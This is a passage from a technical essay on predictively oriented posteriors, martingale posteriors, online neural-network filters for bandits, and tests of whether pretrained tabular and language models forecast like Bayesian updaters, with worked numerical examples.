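The analyst who starts from the median similarly forecasts almost as well as one who starts from the mean, but the intervals for μ contain it 88% of the time instead of 95%. With 100 observations, the expected loss is about 0.003 nats per forecast higher with the median than with the mean. Between the 100th observation and the 10,000th, this extra loss adds up to only 1.3 nats, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Because the poor coverage is almost undetectable from the forecasts, someone who cares about it needs a reason for wanting to locate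 μ itself.

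## Predictively oriented posteriors

An analyst who has no reason to locate μ can instead look for a distribution over parameters that forecasts well. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) defines the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior as the distribution whose averaged forecast scores best on the observed data, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. If a mix of several parameter values forecasts better than any one of them, the PrO posterior stays spread over them no matter how much data arrives.

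### Average score and score of the average

We can write ordinary Bayesian updating as an optimisation over all distributions Q on the parameter. The posterior is the Q that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ E_Q[−log p_θ(xᵢ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term scores each parameter's forecasts separately and averages the scores over Q. Under the log score, the PrO posterior minimises

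(1/n) Σᵢ −log E_Q[p_θ(xᵢ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n

Here the forecasts are averaged first and scored afterwards. The general version allows any proper scoring rule S and a learning rate λₙ. It minimises

(λₙ/n) Σᵢ S(P_Q, xᵢ) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

where P_Q is the averaged forecast. With the log score and λₙ = n, this is the previous formula multiplied by n. Gibbs posteriors, including the prequential posterior, average the scores as ordinary Bayes does.

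The order matters because minus the logarithm is a convex function. Jensen's inequality for such functions gives

−log E_Q[p_θ(x)] ≤ E_Q[−log p_θ(x)]

with equality only if all the parameters in Q give x the same probability. The more they disagree, the larger the gap. When we average the scores, moving weight from a worse parameter to a better one always helps, so as the penalty fades, all the weight goes to the single best parameter. When we score the average, a parameter with a poor overall record can keep some weight because it does well on observations that the others miss. SafeBayes penalises such disagreement, whereas the PrO posterior uses it wherever it improves the forecast.

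In the earlier example with a 0.2 coin, a 0.8 coin and a true probability of 0.6, the ordinary posterior settles on the 0.8 coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the PrO posterior with λₙ = n and even prior weights gives that coin a weight of 0.66, so the forecast probability of heads is 0.597. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is 0.600.

### Two clusters

Suppose half the data come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), but the model is N(θ, 1). The following table gives expected log scores, in nats per observation, for three distributions over θ.

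| Distribution over θ | Average of the scores | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| −2 or 2, equally likely | 5.42 | 2.05 |
| N(0, 4) | 5.42 | 2.22 |

The average score is lowest at 0, so the ordinary posterior concentrates there. Its forecast gives 38% probability to values within half a unit of 0, where only 6% of the data fall. The equal mixture of −2 and 2 gives a forecast that matches the true distribution exactly and scores 1.37 nats per observation better than N(0, 1). The PrO posterior approaches this mixture as data accumulate.

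The last row shows that most of the gain comes from widening the forecast. A smooth spread of θ around 0, with no clusters, scores within 0.17 nats of the best.

*A hands-on introduction to predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, 2026) works through an unequal version of this example, in which about 80% of the 1,000 observations are in the right-hand cluster. The score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a proper score that uses a measure of similarity to compare simulated draws from the forecast with the outcome. Twenty parameter values start as draws from a N(0, 1) prior and move until the average of their forecasts has the same two peaks as the data.

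### Kinds of misspecification

How much the PrO posterior can gain depends on how the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification non-trivial if some average of the model's forecasts has a better expected score than the best single parameter, and trivial if none does. If an average reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in the example of the two clusters, the model allows convex recovery.

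The model N(θ, 1) illustrates all of these cases. If the data come from N(0, 1/4), the model's forecasts are too wide, and averaging makes them wider. The misspecification is trivial, and both posteriors settle at 0. If the data come from N(0, 4), averaging over θ from N(0, 3) reproduces their distribution exactly. Heavy-tailed data fall in between under the log score, because an average can get closer to them than any single normal distribution but can't match them.

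With data from N(0, 4), the PrO posterior tends to N(0, 3), whose standard deviation is 1.73. After 10,000 observations, the standard error of the sample mean is only 0.02. The spread of the PrO posterior therefore makes up for a noise variance that the analyst set too low, rather than measuring uncertainty about the mean. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) shows the same effect in a linear regression with too little noise, where a forerunner of the PrO posterior widens the forecasts by spreading out the intercept.

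### What the theorems guarantee

McLatchie and colleagues assume the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also require the average score on the data to approach its expected value for all distributions Q at once. Scores based on bounded measures of similarity, such as MMD, usually meet this condition, but the log score needs extra restrictions. The prior must put enough probability near the parameters that the best average uses. Finally, λₙ grows roughly like √n, slower than the λₙ = n of ordinary Bayes.

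The main theorem compares the PrO posterior with the Gibbs posterior for the same score. If the model is well specified, the expected score of the PrO forecast is worse than that of the Gibbs forecast by at most a constant times log(n)/√n, though the rate can be slower for the log score. If the misspecification is non-trivial, the PrO forecast is strictly better once n is large enough, and its score approaches that of the best average. With convex recovery, the forecast approaches the true distribution.

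McLatchie and colleagues describe this as dominance in finite samples, but they don't say how large n must be. Their proof requires the error terms to fall below a quarter of the advantage of averaging. In the two-coin example, that advantage is 0.105 nats. If the unspecified constants were all one, the proof would apply only after about 250,000 tosses, although the PrO forecast is clearly better after 100.

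They also prove that the PrO posterior itself converges to the best distribution over the parameters θ. The proof requires convex recovery, and it requires that similar averaged forecasts come only from similar distributions over θ. Their experiments suggest that convergence doesn't depend on convex recovery.

The calibration results concern the next observation, not a parameter. With convex recovery, the forecast probability of any fixed set of outcomes (apart from some boundary cases) tends to its true probability. Under the log score, a stronger result covers sets the analyst chooses after seeing the data. If the PrO forecast gives each such set a probability of 95%, the chance that the set contains a new observation tends to 95%. Without convex recovery, the forecasts generally remain miscalibrated however much data there is.

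Even when the model is correct, the PrO posterior can be much less precise about θ than the ordinary posterior. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1), the model is N(θ, 1), and Q is a normal distribution around 0 with a small standard deviation s. Spreading out θ raises the average of the scores by s²/2, but it raises the score of the average by only about s⁴/4, because the averaged forecast N(0, 1 + s²) hardly differs from N(0, 1). For small s, the penalty for moving away from the prior is −log(s)/n plus a constant. Minimizing the sum of the score and this penalty gives s = n^(−1/2) for the ordinary posterior and s = n^(−1/4) for the PrO posterior. After 10,000 observations, these are 0.01 and 0.1, so the PrO interval for θ is about ten times as wide, although the extra width worsens the score by only 0.000025 nats per forecast.

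McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems imply slow concentration and attribute it to the learning rate. But the calculation above uses λₙ = n, as ordinary Bayes does, so some of the slowness comes from scoring the average.

### Golf putts, house prices and redshifts

A simulated classification task illustrates convex recovery. McLatchie and colleagues scattered 1,000 points over a square. Points in one quadrant all had label 0, those in the opposite quadrant all had label 1, and a coin toss decided the labels of the rest. The model was a logistic regression, which separates the labels with a single straight boundary. Averaging a vertical and a horizontal boundary gives the right probabilities everywhere, because the two agree in the quadrants with fixed labels and disagree in the others. The PrO posterior recovered this average, while the ordinary posterior concentrated on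 one boundary and gave overconfident predictions in the coin-toss quadrants.

McLatchie and colleagues then compared three posteriors on 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a logistic regression of success on distance. The ordinary posterior and a martingale posterior based on the Bayesian bootstrap both concentrated around one pair of coefficients, and their forecasts were much like those of a single fitted curve. The PrO posterior had two modes for the effect of distance and was much less certain about long putts. At middle distances, its distribution for the change in success probability with each extra foot also had two peaks. They suggest there may be two groups of golfers.

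Predictive resampling attributes uncertainty to unseen putts, so the uncertainty disappears once enough putts have been observed. McLatchie and colleagues object that this is unreasonable when no parameter value explains the data. Their example is the Hubble tension, where measurements of the universe's expansion rate contradict the standard model's prediction. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't make cosmologists more confident in any one version of that model.

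The second data set gives the median house price in each of 506 Boston census tracts. The model predicts each price as θ times the average price in neighbouring tracts, plus noise. The PrO posterior had a large mode with θ between 0.8 and 1.0 and a smaller one between 1.2 and 1.4. The smaller mode accounts for expensive tracts surrounded by cheaper ones. The PrO posterior also predicted left-out tracts better than the Gibbs posterior, under both the log score and MMD. Neighbouring prices depend on each other, so the theorems don't cover this case. The data set also records every price above $50,000 as $50,000, which creates a second peak in the prices and weakens the evidence for a distinct group of expensive tracts.

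The largest test used brightness and colours to predict the redshift, or stretching of light, of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The regression had 21 coefficients and a fixed noise variance, but the redshifts had a long upper tail. Ordinary Bayesian intervals were overconfident, especially at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO intervals had much better coverage, and the PrO forecasts had a better log score in tenfold cross-validation. This is good evidence that averaging can repair a poor noise model. A regression with a more suitable noise distribution might also have improved coverage and log score, but the experiment didn't include one.

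### Earlier versions of the idea

Masegosa began from the observation that the ordinary posterior minimises an upper bound on the average of the scores, when the aim is a good score for the average. He tightened Jensen's inequality by subtracting a term for disagreement:

score of the average ≤ average of the scores − E[Var_Q(p_θ(x)) / (2 max_θ p_θ(x)²)]

For two equally weighted parameters that give the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction is 0.16/1.62, or about 0.10. It lowers the bound from 1.20 to 1.10, still well above the averaged forecast's score of 0.69. Minimising the corrected bound therefore favours disagreement between parameters, but less than minimising the averaged forecast's score does.

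McLatchie and colleagues describe three other predecessors. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022) approximated the averaged forecast with a limited number of random parameter draws. Lai and Yao (2024) restricted Q to a convenient family of distributions and penalised its distance from the ordinary posterior, which gives a compromise between prediction and parameter inference. Shen and colleagues (2025) used the MMD version for deterministic simulators, to stop forecasts from becoming overconfident as data accumulate. Under the log score, dropping the penalty gives nonparametric maximum likelihood, a much older method whose solutions may put all the weight on a few isolated parameter values.

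*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) studied a related approximation and also found that it widened the posterior and produced forecasts that described the data better. But the posterior mean still moved further from the parameters that generated the data as the misspecification grew, so orienting a posterior towards prediction doesn't ensure that it recovers the true parameters.

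### Computing the posterior

The PrO posterior has no explicit density, even for simple models. The value of giving weight to one parameter depends on which other parameters already have weight, so the posterior appears on both sides of the equation that defines it. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a population of parameter settings, or particles, that move together. Each particle follows the prior and the data, with some random noise. Under the log score with λₙ = n, the pull from the data on a particle at θ is

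Σᵢ wᵢ(θ) ∇log p_θ(xᵢ), where wᵢ(θ) = p_θ(xᵢ)/P_Q(xᵢ)

In ordinary Bayesian sampling, every weight wᵢ is 1. Here an observation has more weight for a particle that forecasts it better than the population does. In the two-cluster example, suppose one particle is at −1, another is at 1, and we observe x = 2. The particles give this observation densities of 0.004 and 0.242, so its weights are 0.04 and 1.96, and it pulls almost entirely on the particle at 1. Observations near −2 pull mainly on the particle at −1, so the two particles move apart.

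This sampler becomes exact only with infinitely many particles, small steps and a long run. McLatchie and colleagues call computation perhaps the most pressing problem, because the method takes a lot of computing, needs careful tuning and, in its simple form, isn't feasible for high-dimensional models.

McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, removed part of this difficulty. They keep the number of particles, m, fixed and treat all m parameter settings as one large parameter. Its distribution has an explicit density, apart from a constant:

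exp(−mλₙ × Sₙ(θ₁, …, θ_m)) × prior(θ₁) × … × prior(θ_m)

Here Sₙ is the score of the equally weighted average of the m forecasts, averaged over the data. Any standard Markov chain Monte Carlo method can sample from this density, and some can be tuned automatically and avoid the error from finite steps. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the approximation from the exact PrO posterior is at most of order λₙ/m, and the extra error in the forecasts is of order 1/m. A further result for the log score suggests that m should grow like √n, so 10,000 observations would need roughly 100 particles.

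Under the log score, the density also allows a faster sampler when mλₙ/n is a whole number. The sampler alternates between assigning copies of each observation to the particles that fit it well and updating all the particles in parallel. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues tested it on crime counts from 85 French regions in the 1830s. With 256 particles, it produced 4,000 draws in about two minutes, while a standard gradient-based sampler took about four hours. With only 16 particles, it forecast left-out regions significantly better than ordinary Bayes and took about as long to run.

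Another of their examples uses a physical model that predicts how neutrons scatter from calcium nuclei. The model isn't differentiable, so it requires a sampler that doesn't use gradients. The 68% intervals from ordinary Bayes contained only half of the measurements, and the PrO forecasts gave a more realistic range. The PrO posterior for one parameter, which describes how sharp the edge of the nucleus is, also agreed better with the range physicists accept.

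### Detecting a wrong model

If a model is right, the ordinary and PrO forecasts should eventually agree. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, treat a persistent difference between them as a warning that the model is wrong. They measure the difference by MMD, simulate many data sets from the fitted model, and recompute both posteriors for each one. The test rejects the model if the difference on the real data is unusually large relative to the differences on the simulated data.

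The test compares forecasts rather than posteriors because the PrO posterior seems to narrow more slowly even when the model is right. In simulated regressions, the test detected wrong models, and its power rose with the sample size and fell with the number of parameters. The proof that it has the correct false-alarm rate covers only regressions that are linear in the parameters, excludes normal priors, and relies on a condition about convergence rates that nobody has yet verified.

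The full test takes too much computation for many scientific models, so Liu and colleagues also tried comparing the two posteriors by eye. Their example was seismic tomography, which maps the speed of waves underground from their travel times. They simulated 256 travel times between 16 sensors and estimated the speed in 441 grid cells. When the model used the correct sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. When some positions were wrong, the posteriors differed clearly, and the ordinary one was overconfident near the sensors. In the central region, however, the ordinary posterior was wider, so the differences don't directly identify the error.

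The comparison takes about twice as much computation as ordinary Bayes alone. An existing program for a standard particle method needs only a one-line change to include the weights wᵢ.

The taxonomy implies that this diagnostic misses trivial misspecification, where the two forecasts agree even though the model is wrong. For example, a model N(θ, 1) for data from N(0, 1/4) would pass with any amount of data. Checking the one-step-ahead forecasts would reveal the fault quickly, because far too many outcomes would fall near the middle of their forecasts.

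### What the spread of a PrO posterior means

Suppose a fair coin lands heads in exactly half of a million tosses, and we model the tosses as independent with a uniform prior on θ, the probability of heads. The prior forecasts heads with probability 1/2. No distribution over θ scores better on these tosses, and staying at the prior incurs no penalty. The PrO posterior is therefore still uniform after a million tosses, although the model is correct. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because very different distributions over θ give the same forecast for a single toss.

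The PrO objective scores each observation as if it had its own draw of θ. If we draw a new θ for each toss, the uniform distribution gives two heads in a row the correct probability of 1/4. If we draw one θ and keep it for both tosses, the probability is 1/3. The second calculation is right for an ordinary posterior, but not for a PrO posterior.

The golf example has a similar problem. At any one distance, the model can't distinguish two equally common groups of golfers with success rates of 0.4 and 0.8 from one group with a rate of 0.6, because it doesn't link putts by the same player. Only the shape of the success curve over distance can favour two modes. The average of two logistic curves isn't logistic, but neither are many curves that a single group might produce. The two modes are therefore evidence against the logistic curve, but two groups of golfers are only one possible explanation.

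A PrO posterior needs only a prior on the original parameters, which keep their meaning. In the golf model, for example, θ₂ is still the effect of distance on the log-odds of success. The analyst could instead fit a mixture model, which describes the data as coming from several groups, but McLatchie and colleagues argue that this would require priors on the number of groups and their weights, and would multiply the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues make much the same argument.

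These are practical advantages, but they don't completely separate the two approaches. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues show that their approximation under the log score is the posterior of an equally weighted mixture model, with the likelihood raised to the power mλₙ/n. With λₙ = √n, 10,000 observations and 100 particles, this power is one, and the approximation is exactly the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a mixture of 100 equally weighted components. They argue that its purpose differs because the analyst doesn't need to model or identify the groups. This is convincing if the only aim is to forecast putts by unknown golfers, but forecasting a particular golfer's next putt requires a model that learns from that golfer's earlier putts.

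### Prediction without a sequence

The PrO posterior is predictive but not prequential, because its objective scores each observation with a forecast fitted to all the data, including that observation. McLatchie and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no simple rule for computing the next PrO posterior from the current one and a new observation. The new observation changes the averaged forecast, which changes the weights of all the earlier observations.

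An analyst can still make one-step-ahead predictions by refitting after every observation, and score them as usual, but for the golf data this would mean fitting the model thousands of times. The theorems also give only a weak guarantee for the accumulated score. With a correct one-parameter model, exact Bayes typically loses about 5 nats over 10,000 forecasts compared with the true parameter. Adding up a gap of log(n)/√n over the same forecasts gives an upper limit of about 1,400 nats. The actual loss may be far smaller, but nobody has proved a bound for PrO posteriors comparable to the one for exact Bayes.

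McLatchie and colleagues list dependent data as an open question and cite the Boston results as a sign that the benefits extend beyond what the theory covers. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate fell from 0.25 to 0.20 after a public health intervention, but the model assumed a constant rate. The ordinary posterior concentrated on a single compromise rate and was overconfident. The PrO posterior gave wider and more realistic forecasts by averaging over different rates. But it used the same average before and after the intervention, whereas a forecaster who can switch between models could learn that the old rate no longer applied.

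## Neural networks as one-step-ahead predictors

Refitting after every observation is especially hard when the model is a neural network and decisions must be made quickly. A video site, for example, has to choose a recommendation in a fraction of a second, see how long the user watches, and choose again. Exact Bayesian inference would update a distribution over all the network's weights each time. That distribution has no closed form, and sampling from it accurately requires evaluating the network on the past data repeatedly.

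A normal approximation takes less computation, but it needs a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. A small network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 180 units has about 66,000 weights, so the matrix has 4.3 billion entries.

Cruder approximations are feasible to compute, but they may no longer behave like Bayesian inference. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested four popular approximations on synthetic regression and image classification. The approximate posteriors updated inconsistently, lost information from earlier data when data arrived in sequence, and produced forecasts that violated Bayesian coherence. If the posterior that is feasible to compute has these flaws, there is less reason to base predictions on a posterior over weights at all.

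### A filter for the weights

Duran-Martin and colleagues keep a single estimate of the network's weights and a rough covariance for its errors, and use both only to forecast the next outcome. Their earlier version, *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making*, describes the algorithm in detail. The algorithm adapts the Kalman filter, a 1960s method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, by replacing the object's position with the weights.

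The filter splits the weights into those of the last layer, ℓ, and those of the hidden layers, h. Near the current estimate, it treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights. Let L and H be the derivatives of the output with respect to ℓ and h, let Σ_ℓ and Σ_h be the error covariances, and let R be the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The forecast for the next outcome is normal. Its mean is the network's output, and its variance is

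S = L Σ_ℓ Lᵀ + H Σ_h Hᵀ + R

The first two terms come from not knowing the weights, and R would remain even if the weights were known exactly. Once the outcome arrives, the filter multiplies the forecast error ε by a gain for each group of weights:

ℓ ← ℓ + Σ_ℓ Lᵀ S⁻¹ ε

h ← h + Σ_h Hᵀ S⁻¹ ε

It then reduces both covariances. The analyst can also add a little variance at each step, so the filter keeps adapting if the best weights drift.

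A toy network with two weights, ℓ and h, has output ℓ × h × x. Suppose the estimates are ℓ = 2 and h = 0.5, with error variances 1 and 0.1, and the observation noise variance R is 0.35. For x = 1, the forecast mean is 1. The output's derivatives with respect to ℓ and h are 0.5 and 2, so the forecast variance is 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.35 = 1. If the outcome is 2, the forecast error is 1, and the filter raises ℓ by 0.5 and h by 0.2. The network's output becomes 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75, but the linear approximation gives 1.65. The method's theory doesn't cover this error of 0.10.

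The filter, which Duran-Martin and colleagues call HiLoFi, saves the most by simplifying the covariances. It keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer, but for the hidden layers it keeps only the few directions in which the weights are most uncertain. It also drops the correlation between the last-layer and hidden-layer weights. With 50 directions, the network with 66,000 weights needs about 3.3 million numbers instead of 4.3 billion.

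The second simplification matters in the toy network, but the first does not because the network has too few weights. An exact update of the linear approximation would cut the forecast variance due to the weights from 0.65 to 0.23. HiLoFi cuts it only to 0.36 because the outcome mostly gave information about ℓ and h jointly, and the filter does not record that joint information.

Dropping directions makes the covariance matrix singular, so the filter has no proper density over the weights, but its forecast is still a proper distribution as long as R is positive. In this sense the method puts prediction first and uses the weights only to calculate forecasts. The term "martingale posterior" applies more loosely here than in earlier sections, because the filter simulates no future observations. As in those earlier methods, though, the weight estimates would be a martingale if each outcome came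 from the filter's own forecast, because the expected error would then be zero.

Keeping too few directions makes the filter overconfident. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the data, its forecasts were no more uncertain inside the gap when it kept one hidden-layer direction, but became suitably wider there when it kept more. The filter needed one pass through the data, whereas a method that treats only the last layer as uncertain took about 10,000 passes to converge.

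### Recommendations and optimisation

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested the method mainly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The agent has to balance choosing the arm that looks best against trying arms it knows little about. A standard solution is Thompson sampling, which at each step draws one parameter value from the posterior and acts as if it were true. An arm with an uncertain reward sometimes looks best under the sampled value, so the agent tries it.

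The simplest task used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. When the agent saw the correct label after every guess, all the methods forecast about equally well, including those with no measure of uncertainty. When it learned only whether its guess was right, HiLoFi and two variants that need less computation earned the highest average rewards over ten runs. So estimating uncertainty was useful when the agent's choices determined what it would learn.

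A harder task used records from a video service whose users' behaviour changed over time. HiLoFi had the highest average daily reward, and only one of its own variants ran faster. That variant was more than ten times as fast as VBLL, a competing last-layer method that refits to stored data, and had a slightly higher total reward than VBLL. Duran-Martin and colleagues had set the drift variance to zero for this task, so HiLoFi did well without explicitly allowing for change.

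Results were more mixed for Bayesian optimisation, which aims to find the maximum of an unknown function in few evaluations. The test functions had between 2 and 200 inputs. VBLL found better maxima overall but took longer. Another rival method was worst on the functions with few inputs but best on the one with 200. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Gaussian processes, the usual choice for such problems, because they had fixed settings and used only 20 stored points. Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning improves them but takes much more computation.

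According to the published abstract, inference is 10 to 100 times faster than with classical Thompson sampling, and decisions are comparable or better. These experiments are good evidence that the filter produces useful forecasts with little computation. They provide weaker evidence about the rule that turns forecasts into decisions, because the competing methods that sampled also used it.

### Sampling an outcome or sampling a mean

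Classical Thompson sampling draws a possible mean reward for each arm, whereas the rule in the earlier version draws a possible outcome from each arm's forecast and picks the arm with the highest draw. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe the published method the same way: "we sample from the posterior predictive for decision making". Unless R is zero, a draw from the forecast includes the noise in the outcome as well as uncertainty about the mean.

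This can be costly. Suppose the agent already knows that two arms have mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, each with normal noise of variance 1. The difference between the two sampled outcomes has mean 0.5 and variance 2, so the worse arm wins with probability

Φ(−0.5/√2) ≈ 0.36

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The agent has nothing left to learn, but it will choose the worse arm 36% of the time for ever. The table compares this with other rules for the same two arms.

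| Rule | Choices of the worse arm | Reward lost per 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled outcome per arm | 36% | 181 |
| Average of 10 sampled outcomes per arm | 13% | 66 |
| Average of 100 sampled outcomes per arm | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| One sampled mean per arm | 0% | 0 |
| Better arm, except for a random choice 5% of the time | 2.5% | 12.5 |

The damage depends on how large the noise is compared with the gap between the arms. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, sampling single outcomes would pick the worse arm only 0.02% of the time. The rewards in the digit task are also almost free of noise, because each image has one correct label. Video watch time is much less predictable, so the rule could pick worse arms more often there.

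In the optimisation tests, Duran-Martin and colleagues set R to zero, so the samples contained only uncertainty about the function. That works because the test functions have no noise. With noisy rewards, setting R to zero everywhere would also make the filter treat each outcome as exact and fit the noise. It is better to keep R when updating the weights and leave it out when sampling for a decision, which is easy because the filter calculates the two parts of the variance separately.

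Many forecasters give a distribution for the next outcome without separating out how much of its spread comes from ignorance, so anyone who wants to know that has to simulate. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) develops a version of Thompson sampling for this case and gives a bound on the reward lost. The agent only has to simulate observations from a joint forecast of several outcomes.

The agent needs a joint forecast because averaging many draws from an unchanged next-step forecast would remove the uncertainty due to ignorance along with the noise. It must therefore update the forecast after each draw. This procedure, called predictive resampling, lets the agent explore without a posterior over weights, but it works only if the forecaster responds sensibly to its own simulated data.

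### Pretrained forecasters for tables

TabPFN is a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others. It is a prior-data fitted network, a type trained on synthetic data sets drawn from many combinations of prior and likelihood. A user supplies a table and a new row with one entry missing, and the network returns a distribution for that entry without further training. Learning from examples in the input, with fixed weights, is called in-context learning.

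Training a network to predict synthetic data leads to Bayesian forecasts. For example, the data might be tosses of millions of simulated coins whose probabilities of heads are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the coins that gave seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss lands heads 8/12 of the time. A network trained to minimise the log score therefore learns to forecast 8/12 for these coins, which is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior, without calculating a posterior. TabPFN approximates Bayesian forecasts in the same way, for a much broader prior defined only by the program that generates its training data.

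The forecast for one entry does not measure how well the data determine a mean, a quantile or a regression coefficient. Nagler and Rügamer address this problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). They found that TabPFN's forecasts are not a martingale, so they used the network only for the starting forecast and continued the simulation with a copula update. This keeps the guarantee of convergence, but the analyst again has to choose how smooth the copula should be.

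In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues keep using the network throughout the simulation. For each new row, they draw the known columns at random from the existing rows, as in the Bayesian bootstrap, and draw the remaining column from TabPFN's forecast. The rest of the procedure is ordinary predictive resampling, applied to a quantity such as the coefficients of a logistic regression.

TabPFN's forecasts do not depend on the order of the rows, so the analyst can skip the averaging over row orders that the copula method requires. But extending a table from 100 rows to 1,000, and doing so 500 times, takes 450,000 forecasts.

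Ng and colleagues report that the resulting 95% regions have coverage close to 95%. These regions often did better than those from hand-designed martingale posteriors and standard Bayesian models, while also being tighter. In one illustration, the posterior narrowed around the true coefficients as the real table grew.

They could not prove that the simulation converges. Visual checks suggested that TabPFN departs slightly from both the martingale condition and the weaker condition of Battiston and Cappello. They regard the good coverage as evidence that these conditions are stricter than necessary.

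### How a small bias can hide

That conclusion is reasonable for simulations of moderate length, but coverage can't establish that a limit exists. Suppose 100 real observations have variance 1, and the forecaster's mean is always 0.01 too high, compared with the average of the data so far. Each simulated value then pushes the average up slightly. By the time the data set has N values, the expected shift is

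0.01 × log(N/100)

The shift grows without limit, so the martingale posterior doesn't exist. At N = 1,000, though, the shift is only 0.023, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.095. Coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls from 93.7% to 93.0%. It would be slightly below 95% even without the bias, because the simulation stops early. At N = 1,000,000, the shift is 0.092 and coverage is about 85%.

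Ng and colleagues monitor convergence by tracking the average distance between the estimate on the completed data and the estimate on the real data. This distance should level off as N grows. In the example, it rises from 0.078 at N = 1,000 to 0.088 at N = 10,000. Without bias, it would rise from 0.076 to 0.079. On a plot, the two curves would be hard to tell apart, particularly with only a few hundred simulated tables.

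An analyst who stops simulating at a moderate N can get good intervals from a rule that has no limiting posterior. The intervals depend partly on N, and more simulation can make them worse. This may be acceptable for a parameter that is useful for making decisions now, but it is a poor basis for claims about the long-run distribution of the parameter implied by the network's predictions.

### Are a language model's forecasts Bayesian?

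Language models also learn in context. Given a list of coin tosses as text, a model assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of the next toss. Whether those forecasts are Bayesian depends on which conditions we require them to meet.

The weakest requirement is coherence, which Dawid defines as deriving all forecasts from one joint distribution by conditioning. A language model with fixed weights meets it automatically, because the product of its next-token forecasts is a joint distribution over whole texts. An untrained network meets it too, so coherence alone does not show how well a model learns.

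A stronger requirement is that the model treat the tosses as exchangeable, since its forecasts then come from some prior over the coin's probability of heads. Two consequences are easy to test. Reordering the past tosses should not change the forecast, and the forecasts should be a martingale. To test the latter, we give the model a record of tosses, let it generate thousands of continuations, and compare its average forecast several tosses later with its current one. If the current forecast is 60% and the later average is 55%, the model fails.

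Falck and colleagues tested language models for the martingale property in 2024. *TabMGP* cites their work, along with two later analyses, for the finding that the forecasts of pretrained networks need not be martingales. It also gives a structural reason to expect order effects in language models: they encode the position of each example in the text. Language models are also trained to predict text of every kind, and most text changes meaning when shuffled. The models of 2024 were far weaker than current ones, so a failure by one of them does not settle whether a current model would fail.

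Shirvaikar (2025), in *Prediction-powered machine learning for model selection and uncertainty*, argues that c.i.d. updates can characterise a model's coherence, which would allow Bayesian-style uncertainty even for a model with no posterior. One of his checks for exchangeability computes the log joint probability of the same data in several orders and takes the variance. The variance is zero for an exchangeable forecaster, because it assigns the data the same probability in every order.

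A forecaster can fail this check and still be exactly Bayesian. The earlier analyst gives 99% prior weight to independent tosses and 1% to the sticky rule. Her joint probability is 0.00184 for four heads followed by four tails, but 0.00157 for four of each in strict alternation. She should treat these sequences differently because a long run is evidence of stickiness. Her forecasts are not c.i.d. either, because after a head, the sticky part of her mixture gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss but 0.82 on the one after.

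Taking order into account might make sense for a language model too, because people who write down sequences of tosses often have a pattern in mind. The test therefore shows only that the model's implied beliefs are not exchangeable. That is a mistake if the prompt makes clear that the tosses are independent, but otherwise it may be reasonable.

### The cost in code length

Neither test measures how much worse the forecasts are. For that we can compare the model's accumulated log score with that of a Bayesian reference. Let M be the reference's joint distribution and Q the model's. If the data come from M, the expected excess score of the model is

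E_M[log M(x₁, …, xₙ) − log Q(x₁, …, xₙ)] = D(M ‖ Q)

This is also a difference in code length. A compression program that uses a forecaster's probabilities needs about −log₂ p bits to store an outcome to which the forecaster gave probability p, so better forecasts produce a shorter file.

Suppose a forecaster starts from the coin rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) but adds 0.02 to the forecast on odd-numbered tosses and subtracts 0.02 on even-numbered ones. Its forecasts are not a martingale, since they are expected to fall by 0.04 from an odd toss to the next. With 10,000 simulated continuations, the standard error of the difference between the shares of heads on two successive tosses is about 0.007, so the test would almost certainly detect the drop. But for a fair coin, the adjustment increases the expected log loss by only about 0.0008 nats per toss. Over 1,000 tosses, this adds 1.2 bits to a compressed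 file of just over 1,000 bits.

The following table adds the rule, from an earlier section, that starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. The last column gives the expected extra loss on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, relative to a forecaster who knows the coin is fair.

| Forecaster | Martingale | Exchangeable | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) | Yes | Yes | 2.7 |
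| Coin rule with a wobble of 0.02 | No | No | 3.5 |
| A tenth of the way towards each outcome | Yes | No | 28 |

The rule that passes the martingale test has eight times the loss of the one that fails it. On a sticky coin, even the rule in the first row, which meets both Bayesian requirements exactly, would score much worse than a forecaster that used the pattern. Coherence tests don't measure these losses because they compare a model's forecasts with one another, not with the outcomes used to score them.

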